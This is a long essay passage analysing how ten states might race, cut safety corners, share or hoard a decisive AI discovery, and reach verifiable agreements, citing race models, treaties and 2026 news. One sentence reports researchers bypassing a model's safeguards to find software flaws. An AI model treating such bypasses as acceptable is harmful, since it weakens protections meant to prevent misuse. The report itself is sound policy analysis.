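William Wohlforth and colleagues (2007) examined older systems of states, many of them outside Europe, and found that one state often came to dominate. The others waited for each other to act, misjudged which state was most dangerous, or failed to copy the leader's methods. In ancient China, coalitions attacked the state of Qin in 318 and 241 BC and failed. Qin made separate deals with some of its rivals while it fought others, and by 221 BC it had conquered all six remaining states.

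A could try the same approach, and it would need only a few followers. If three of the nine join A, A's side makes 70 discoveries a month and the other six make 60. Each follower also knows that the early joiners will probably get the best terms. A coalition of all nine therefore looks unlikely to meet the threat in time unless A frightens them badly. A coalition of five or six neighbors with a history of cooperation seems more likely to succeed.

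### Cutting corners on safety

More competitors may also make each one less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this could happen. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

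The level of safety each team chooses depends on what it knows. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so doubling the number of teams halves their safety. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The second team can win by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains nothing by undercutting if the leader keeps its safety at or below Δ/e. With a gap of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader therefore accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The average gap between the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as the number of teams grows.

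Their formulas give these chances of disaster at maximum enmity:

| µ | What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| 2 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| 10 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Their own capability | 1% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% | 38% |

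Not knowing teams' capabilities is never more dangerous here than knowing them. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The table has one exception: when µ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Lower enmity (e) reduces the risk in every case. At µ = 2, ten teams that know everyone's capability have a 65% chance of disaster when e = 0.5, compared with 82% at higher enmity.

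These percentages aren't forecasts, since µ and e are invented and real developers don't pick a single safety number. But the size of the gap still matters for A. Before the discovery A and B are level, which is the worst position in the public version of the model. A large, visible lead would give A room to take precautions, and a theft by B would remove it. A successful theft could therefore make B less likely to attack and A more likely to cut corners.

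*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. In its two-state version, the better performer is more likely, but not certain, to win, and a parameter m sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and 52% at m = 1. Races with a higher m are generally more dangerous. In the case plotted, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer below it. This is because states cut fewer corners on safety when they can see they are far apart and more when they can see they are close, and the second effect is larger only when small leads are decisive.

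The historical cases illustrate this more than they prove it. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The United States couldn't check, assumed it was behind and built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear program and provoked no race. A state that is behind in the race to AGI and bluffs about its progress might likewise cause its rivals to speed up.

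Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race between two states in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its own care adds less to everyone's safety. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two contribute equally to the danger, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster. With ten states running experiments, A could take every precaution and still be harmed by an accident in J's experiments.

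*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can use a technology now or wait until they understand it. A follower that is far behind or moderately hostile gives up. The follower that takes the most risk is more hostile and close enough to win if it gambles, and in that situation the shared risk falls if it catches up. Ten states spread over twelve months could include several such followers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a test of a two-player race with human subjects, and its title gives the result.

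A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), describes competing companies. It assumes that a laboratory gains the full benefit of arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the model, two laboratories put 11% of their compute into making AI more capable and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three put in 50% and face 75%, and four or five put in 95% and face 81%. The model takes the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the differences between the risks are informative. Ten laboratories would have a stronger incentive to hurry, but they would already be at the 95% ceiling on compute, so the risk would stay at 81%. Most of the harm from extra competitors comes as their number rises from two to four.

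One state's restraint may accomplish even less among ten states than between two. In Gan's model, if one of N laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize for winning is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each would have without it. That multiple is 3 for three laboratories and 80 for ten. Below that threshold, rivals with room to accelerate do so, because each now has a slightly better chance of winning and more to gain from extra effort. Governments may reason in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that countries face a harder choice between capability and safety when they think others aren't taking comparable measures.

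### What the weaker states can do

A state with little hope of winning still has to live with the winner, and the number of serious contenders may be shrinking. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures how concentrated frontier-model production is by country, using the sum of the squared percentage shares. This index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. The change is equivalent to going from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8. The same kind of index for suppliers on one large platform is near 1,150, equivalent to almost nine companies with equal shares. A weak state can therefore choose among many sellers, but most of them fall under just two governments.

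A weak state's simplest choice is to ally with a leader such as A. Timing matters more with ten states than with two. If A needs three partners to outweigh the rest, the third can ask for a lot, but the fourth can ask for much less because A already has enough. A's promises are also reliable only while A needs the partner, and A could end access as suddenly as the United States did with Mythos. A weak state might get more lasting terms from other followers, which will need it for as long as A is ahead.

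Selling a scarce input gives a state the most leverage when several states want it and few can supply it. Energy gives little leverage, because a developer can build its data center in another country with cheap power. Advanced chips give much more. If nobody sells A new chips, A's research speed is proportional to its share of world compute, and world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, then A starts at four times the followers' pace and falls back to it after about 14 months. Its lead over B peaks at about 16 months of work at the old pace, when it would have reached 42 without the embargo. The embargo hurts A badly, but it takes more than a year to remove A's speed advantage, and A could use that time to build its own factories or threaten the seller.

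The seller may not be free to choose its customers either. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government held back a license for ASML to ship its most advanced chip-making machine to China. The Netherlands had a near-perfect monopoly and still found it hard to refuse an ally. Having ten buyers raises the price of a scarce input, but more states might then punish the seller for supplying somebody else.

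A weak state could instead agree to stop pursuing the most dangerous technology if the leader shares some of its other discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this deal. Shared knowledge would work better than cash because it keeps the weaker state close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal requires a moderate gap between the two states, because a follower that is nearly level won't quit and one that is far behind has nothing to threaten the leader with. The paper compares the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

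That treaty is also an example of brokering. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons program and belonged to no military alliance, began the campaign at the United Nations in 1958 that led to the treaty ten years later. A broker needs to be able to talk to every side and have little to gain from the outcome. J is better placed than B in this respect, since nobody would expect J to win, but J would still benefit if the other nine slowed down and it didn't. J would probably have to open its own laboratories to inspectors before the others believed it.

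## Whether the leader hoards, sells, shares or dominates

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one group could use a breakthrough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and others. Much of the argument was about software copies of human brains, called emulations, but whoever built them first would face the same choice as A between keeping the method and sharing it.

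Yudkowsky imagined several states racing to build emulations that could do research, with the winner only one day ahead. The emulations would do more than a year's work in the first hour if computers could already run them at 10,000 times human speed. They might use that work to become ten times as fast, and then do eleven years' work in the second hour. The winner could publish its method, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a way to run emulations ten times faster. In a day, an honest partner's emulations would do about 27 years' work at 10,000 times human speed, while a cheating partner's would do about 274.

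This argument depends on an enormous speed-up, but A's method only multiplies its speed by four, so a one-day lead gives A just three extra days of progress. The argument also requires that powerful hardware already be available when the breakthrough comes. Yudkowsky accepted that emulations developed on slow computers would give nobody a special advantage. His scenario also assumed advanced nanotechnology, without which even very fast researchers would have to wait for factories and experiments.

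Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave such a project to a private firm. But a one-day lead would hardly give a president time to understand them. Shulman added that a project's members might seize control for reasons they thought good, such as disarming dictatorships or preventing something worse.

Hanson replied in *Total Tech Wars* (2008) that people can describe any big technology as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes it does. If a group's rivals think it will settle for nothing less than victory, they may stop trading with it and prepare to fight, which gives it a reason to act as they feared. Hanson granted that one group could gain enormous wealth if it found the last missing piece of AGI when computers were already cheap. But he thought governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being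 first, and he wanted firms to seek profits and come to depend on one another.

A reader objected that a state might work out that total war was its best plan, whatever the others believed. The four-period example of preventive war supports this objection, since B attacks even though both sides have full information. Hanson's argument is stronger when the facts are unclear. B attacks only if it is sure enough that the discovery will shift the odds, so careless talk about dominance could start a war.

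### What each choice does to the gap

In the next table, A and B start at the same level, A's method makes A four times as fast, and access to A's models would double B's speed (an invented figure).

| A's choice | A's speed | B's speed | Gap after a year, in months of work at the old pace | Months B then needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoard the method | 4 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Sell access | 4 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
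| Sell access and buy more compute with the income | 5 | 2 | 36 | 18 |
| Sell access, then cut it off after a year | 4 | 2, then 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Share the method on the first day | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the income lets A speed up from four to five, A ends the year as far ahead in capability as if it had hoarded, but B can catch up in half the time. But if serving customers takes a quarter of A's compute, and research speed is proportional to compute, A's speed falls to three and the gap after a year is only 12 months.

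Hoarding has a less visible cost, the money others would have paid for access. It also frightens followers most, because they fall behind fastest and have nothing to lose by breaking off relations. Access slows their decline, but if A withdraws it, the time B needs to catch up suddenly doubles from 12 months to 24.

### Announcing a discovery while hiding it

A can admit that it has found something without revealing what it is. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) did this on December 5, 2026, in a joint statement about weaknesses in internet cryptography that each had found while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

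Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Unlike those attacks, the December weaknesses affected systems in use, although the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

Defenders learned of the danger from the announcement and can move to newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Every rival also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The companies probably considered this a small loss because they expected others to make similar discoveries. Two laboratories had already done so separately, which suggests the companies were right.

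A would gain less from an announcement like this. Followers can replace a weak cipher, but they have no similar defense against a rival whose research runs four times as fast as theirs. Telling them about the method would alarm them without helping them, unless A also offered them something.

### Selling answers and keeping the recipe

Selling access over a network brings in money and shows A what its customers are working on. It also lets A cut off anyone it distrusts.

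Buyers can still learn a good deal from the answers, and not only through distillation. A buyer keeps what it has bought, so a proof, a program or a chip design remains useful after A cuts off access. A follower could also use A's models for its own AI research. A could forbid this, but violations would be hard to detect because much AI research looks like ordinary programming.

Anthropic already limits what some customers can learn. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older model, according to Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*. Approved partners can use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking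 abilities to trusted testers at first.

Commercial pressure can make such limits brief. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organizations use a Mythos-class model, then released a safer public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But three months is a long time for A, which does a year's work in that period.

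### Selling the recipe itself

A could instead sell the method, but buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information in 1962.

Suppose the method would be worth 100 to B if it worked on B's machines, and B thinks there is a 30% chance that it would. B will pay at most 30. If A wants at least 50 to make up for its lost lead, they make no deal, even though both would gain if the method worked. Inside a country, a patent lets an inventor show an idea to buyers because the law forbids them to use it without paying, but no court could reliably enforce a patent against B's government.

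Without revealing the method, A could show that its models are good by solving problems that B chose, such as mathematical conjectures whose proofs a computer can check. But this wouldn't show that the method would work with B's chips and staff. B could also agree to pay once its research had sped up, but it would then have a reason to deny the speedup.

Because A has nine possible buyers, it can also charge one of them for not telling the others. The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that an inventor without a patent can reveal an idea to one firm and then threaten to tell a competitor unless the firm pays. If the method is worth 100 to B when no other follower has it, and 40 when C has it too, B should pay up to 60 to keep C from learning it. B would still have to trust A not to take the money and tell C anyway, and A would run the risk that B resells the method.

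### Governments that control the seller

A company can keep a promise of access only if its government allows it. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the cutoff, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

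The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger, because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government computing power for joint research and earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the government had relaxed them.

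Shulman had expected a president to nationalize a firm with a decisive technology. In this case the government owned none of the company but gained a large say over who could use its product. One expert expected the suspension to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

China's draft export controls of October 2026 take a nearly opposite approach. They cover 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment abroad of models containing them, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive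 national data and of the technology behind AI agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure. It would also restrict exports of some AI chip designs.

Unlike the American order, which stopped the sale of a service, the Chinese draft lets companies sell the service but is meant to keep the know-how behind it in China. China might be stricter with a decisive model. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

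### Publishing the method

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expects more openness to do mostly good in the short term, because many people can use an idea once someone has found it. In the long term, openness about source code and science could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. A developer that slowed down to make its AI safe might then lose the race. Openness about safety techniques and goals seems better to Bostrom, because it lets outsiders help with safety and see what the developer intends.

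Bostrom's worry applies especially to A. If A publishes a method everyone can use on the first day, all ten states work four times as fast. J, which was twelve months behind, could reach A's current position in three. Before the discovery, A could have paused for four months to test its models and still been eight months ahead of J. If it takes the same pause after publishing, all nine followers overtake it.

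If the leader publishes its method, the other states no longer need to fear that it alone will dominate. But they may begin to fear one another, and anyone with enough compute could misuse the method. The leader could instead keep the method secret, publish its safety research and let outsiders examine its plans. The other states would then learn something about its present intentions, but little about what its next government will want.

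Bostrom also points out that the answer may depend on whose interests count. People alive today could benefit from getting advanced AI sooner, and some would otherwise die before it came. Future generations have more to lose from an accident than from a delay.

### Going for dominance

To dominate the others, the leader would have to keep its method secret and use its lead while it lasts. In 1991 a US-led coalition with much better technology defeated Iraq, which had one of the world's largest armies, in a 100-hour ground war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition didn't try to govern the country afterwards. The leader might have to disarm several nuclear states at about the same time, and then keep control of them.

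Even if this were possible, A's rulers might not want to take the risk. Suppose A produces a tenth of the world's output and AI will eventually make world output 100 times as large. If A keeps its tenth, it becomes 100 times as rich. If it takes everything, it becomes 1,000 times as rich, and if it tries and fails, it stays as rich as it is today.

Rulers who care only about total output should try for dominance if their chance of success is above about 10%. Rulers who value each tenfold increase equally would count two such increases for keeping the tenth and three for dominance, so they need a chance of more than two thirds. If failure would leave A with a hundredth of today's output, they need more than 80%. A government that mainly wants its citizens to live well should therefore usually prefer a peaceful share. One that cares about rank or ideology, or expects someone else to take over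 if it doesn't, might try for dominance at much worse odds.

### Offers that followers could believe

On the same numbers, A could give away half its gains and still be 50 times as rich as before. Followers may doubt that A will pay, because of the commitment problem. They may also value being able to defend themselves more than money, since a rich state that can't resist A keeps its wealth only as long as A allows.

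Shulman noticed a similar difficulty in 2008. A firm could promise lenders absurdly high interest if it achieved an intelligence explosion, but no court could then make it pay. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which an AI company commits in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. A state could enforce that commitment against a company, but probably nobody could enforce one against A if it were dominant.

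A's offer is more credible if it changes what followers could do if A broke its word. In the four-period example, B attacks because its chance of winning a war is 0.4 now and 0.1 later. If A hands over something that keeps B's later chance at q, B can count on 3q − 0.1 from the periods after the first. A then has to raise B's total to the 1.5 that B expects from fighting now.

| B's later chance of winning (q) | What B can count on after the first period | What A must pay B in the first period | Result |
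|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace, barely |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | Peace |

A gets 2.5 whenever there is peace and 2.3 from war, so it gains by helping B stay strong enough to resist, even though this gives up some of A's advantage.

A could give B compute. Chips on B's soil, running on B's electricity, are harder to withdraw than access to A's servers, provided that A hasn't built in a remote off switch. But a single delivery wouldn't reassure B for long. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a fixed stock of chips loses half its share in about seven months. And if research speed is proportional to compute, B would need four times A's compute to match A's pace without having the method. A would therefore have to keep delivering chips, and probably also hand over the method or a copy of the weights.

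Joint control would give followers a say in how A uses its model. A could encrypt the weights and divide the key using Adi Shamir's 1979 technique, so that at least six of the ten states would have to cooperate to run the model. A could cheat by keeping an unencrypted copy or training another model in secret, so the followers would also need inspectors.

Shared ownership is a weaker guarantee. Hanson thought that firms might mind a rival's win less if they owned large shares in one another, but an owner may not receive its share. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion to the project behind Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with its plant in France, and acquired an indirect 10% stake that entitled it to some of the output. Iran's new government canceled the arrangement after the 1979 revolution and later tried to claim the uranium. France refused to deliver it, and the two countries settled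 the dispute over the loan in 1991. Iranian officials have since cited the affair as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

The ten states could most easily agree on sharing before any of them made the discovery. If all were equally likely to win, each would have a one-in-ten chance of taking everything. That chance is worth 0.3 steps on average on the scale above, if the losers stay as they are, while sharing is worth two steps to each state. Once A has the discovery, it may think its chance of taking everything is well above two thirds, and then it no longer wants the deal.

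Signing an agreement wouldn't be enough, because A could still back out. The states would have to start sharing before the discovery, for example by placing data centers in several countries and letting followers' engineers work in A's laboratories. Those engineers would be a serious security risk. They would also make A's promise more believable, because if A sent them home after the discovery, they would take what they knew about the method with them.

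## Agreements that could hold among ten states

Foreign engineers in A's laboratories would make an agreement more believable, but the ten states first have to want one. Whether a state wants one depends on what it expects to gain by racing while the others hold back, and on how likely it thinks they are to hold back.

### Two games with the same choices

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they use these payoffs to show how its supporters see the choice between two states:

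| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case. So does B, and both end up with 2 instead of 3.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, with payoffs like these:

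| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Racing is still the best response to a rival that races. But if B holds back, A gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. The outcome is stable if both states race or if neither does, and both prefer that neither does.

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ mainly in what a state expects from racing alone. Suppose dominance is worth 5, and a race that ends in war or in losing control of the AI is worth 0. The prisoner's dilemma payoff of 4 for racing alone then corresponds to an 80% chance of dominance. If a state puts that chance below 60%, it expects less from racing alone than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

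Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects AI to bring dominance should think a race for it is unlikely to end well. An AI that could defeat a nuclear power would give rivals a reason to attack and would be hard to control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain enormous power over their own country.

Doubting that dominance is possible weakens the incentive to race but doesn't remove it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those payoffs, racing still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 either way. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. For restraint to be clearly better, states must also believe that racing is dangerous.

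All ten states must also believe that they are in a trust dilemma. If B sees a prisoner's dilemma instead, it races whatever the others do, and then A has to race as well. If each state had a 90% chance of seeing a trust dilemma, independently of the others, all ten would see one only 35% of the time. A's discovery makes this shared belief harder to reach, because it gives A a reason to think that racing alone would now end well.

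### How much trust is enough

In a trust dilemma, a state can hold back without being sure that its rival will do the same. If p is the chance that state B holds back, state A expects a payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better for A when p is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

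An agreement among ten states requires much more trust than one among fewer states. If one racing state does as much harm as nine, the leading state, A, has to believe that all nine followers will hold back.

| Payoffs: all hold back, race alone, all race, hold back alone | Trust needed in a single rival | Trust needed in each of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 11% | 78% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 50% | 93% |

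Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance that its own project will end in disaster. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. Inspections that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision. With nine independent rivals, the chance for each would have to be below about 1.2% to keep the combined chance below 10%.

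### Deals held together by threats

Even states in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they face the same choice every year. Suppose they all hold back until someone cheats, and then all race forever. With the payoffs above, restraint is worth 3 a year. A cheater gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, unless it wins a decisive lead before the others react, in which case it keeps getting 4. If w is the chance of such a win, and each state values next year at a fraction δ of this year, cheating doesn't pay as long as

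δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/2

If δ is 0.9, the deal holds while w is at most 44%. Slow detection raises w for every state, and a discovery like A's raises it for A. The threat to resume racing does little to deter a state that expects to win before the others resume.

Stafford and Trager, in a preliminary draft on trading knowledge for restraint, model a similar threat between two unequal states, a leader and a follower. Research produces discoveries at random, and sometimes accidents that hurt both states. Any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The two states can make a deal in which the follower stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting as they would without one, which usually means racing.

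Such a deal can require a moderate gap. In one worked case, where the penalty for losing the race is 4 per period, the deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the penalty were only 1, the leader wouldn't share at any gap, because it would have too little to fear from a race. A larger penalty for losing can therefore make a deal easier.

The deal can hold despite some secrecy. A follower that could do research unseen may still prefer to keep receiving the leader's knowledge, especially if transformative AI is far off or accidents are costly. If the follower can't see what the leader discovers, the leader can share knowledge on a fixed schedule. But a leader that has a run of bad luck in its research may have nothing left to share. The deal then collapses because the follower can't tell this from cheating.

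In the model, though, the leader never shares its final discovery. The follower gives up the race in return for knowledge gained along the way, and accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first. So the model is good evidence that a deal could last until something like A's discovery, but it offers B little reason to accept A's dominance afterwards.

Stafford and Trager's historical example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, shows why followers need leverage. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. States without the bomb, some of them capable of building one, objected to a permanent division between states that had it and states that didn't. These states got promises of help with civilian nuclear technology before the United Nations approved the treaty in 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons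 and only nine have them, although some studies find that civilian help made states more likely to seek the bomb.

The treaty also lets a member leave on three months' notice. In three months A would gain nine months on B.

### Before anyone knows who will win

Suppose a rule requires whichever of the ten states makes a decisive discovery to share it. The discoverer loses 5 by sharing, and each of the other nine gains 1. If all ten are equally likely to make the discovery, each expects to gain 0.9 and lose 0.5, so all of them should sign. Once one state has made the discovery, it is certain to lose 5 under the same rule.

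The nine followers gain 9 in total, so they could in principle pay 6 to A and still gain 3. But they couldn't inspect the secret they were buying, and A may soon be able to ignore them.

Even before the discovery, the states most likely to make it have the least reason to sign. A state gains from the rule only if its chance of making the discovery is below one sixth. If A and B each have a 25% chance, they refuse, and the rule binds only the other eight states, which are each unlikely to make the discovery. Overconfidence has the same effect as a real lead. Two states can both believe they have a 70% chance of making the discovery, though at least one of them must be wrong.

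Milder terms might persuade A and B to sign. Suppose the discoverer could use the method alone for six months, and this reduced its loss to 2 and everyone else's gain to 0.8. A state would then sign if its chance of making the discovery were below about 29%. Six months alone with the method would put A 18 months ahead of B at the old pace, or four and a half months ahead at the new pace once B had the method too. To sign, B would have to be confident that A couldn't win in that time.

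An early agreement has other weaknesses. Governments have less reason to hurry before anything alarming has happened, and they would have to write rules for a discovery that nobody can yet describe. If the rules were vague, A could argue that they didn't cover its method.

### What inspectors can see

| What they check | Main evidence | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, audits of data centers | Fairly well, because very few companies make advanced chips |
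| Power use | Satellite images, electricity records | Well for large sites, poorly for many small ones |
| Large training runs | Logs and monitoring equipment at known sites | Fairly well, if inspectors know where the chips are |
| An algorithmic idea | Whistleblowers, interviews, results that are too good for the compute | Poorly |

The agreement in *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, relies mostly on tracking chips. The United States and China put their chips in data centers that the other side can audit, and auditors at the factories check where new chips go. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a member of the project's team, the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in these data centers.

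The other 1.5% of chips would matter more each year as algorithms improved. A hidden project with those chips would have about one sixty-sixth of the compute at the declared sites. If the two countries froze AI at the level the declared sites can reach today, and the compute needed for that level kept halving every eight months, the hidden project would reach the limit in about four years. If it had A's method, and the method made algorithms improve four times as fast, it would need about one year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that threats to sabotage data centers can slow AI progress but can't stop algorithms from improving.

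The access inspectors need to catch cheating can also expose secrets a rival could exploit. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Keeping large training clusters separate from military AI would reduce this risk. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman thought in 2024 that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, but that looks doubtful in 2026, when companies use the models they sell to speed up their own AI research.

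A can't show inspectors an algorithmic idea without giving it away. It could let them watch its chips without revealing the method. To prove that it had no secret method, A would have to give inspectors access to every document and conversation, and even then they might miss something. Inspectors could look for indirect signs, such as a model that performs much better than its declared compute should allow, but A could hide its best model too.

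People may be the best source of information about secret projects. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, a project with five hundred staff would almost certainly produce a whistleblower within a year, while one with ten people probably wouldn't. Secret projects could become that small as AI agents take over more of the research.

Agreements on compute are therefore most useful when a discovery needs a lot of it. If A's method required a tenth of the world's AI compute, inspectors could control its use even after the idea had leaked to everyone, but if it ran on a few thousand chips, they might have no warning. The ten states would then have to open up their research, or stay close enough in capability that no single discovery could decide the race.

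### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, after developing the atomic bomb, the United States tried to negotiate an agreement to control atomic energy. A committee of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded in March that inspections alone would fail. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants. On June 14, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, under which no country could veto penalties for violators.

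The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls. In July, while the talks continued, the Americans tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

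Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own program while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs in return for promises they couldn't check. American scientists would have kept their know-how under either plan. A would face the same problem, and it would get worse during the talks. If A insisted on a year of inspections before sharing its method, its lead over B would reach 36 months before it had shared anything.

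The failure fits the argument that a discovery makes agreement harder, but it is weak evidence because Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. So a discovery may not rule out agreement forever, and A and B might find it easier to agree once B had the method too.

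### What current proposals would do with the discovery

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. A discovery made there would belong to all the members from the start, and none of them could use it to get ahead of the others. But the researchers would take their knowledge of it home. The consortium would also need inspectors, because a member could still make a discovery secretly in its own laboratories.

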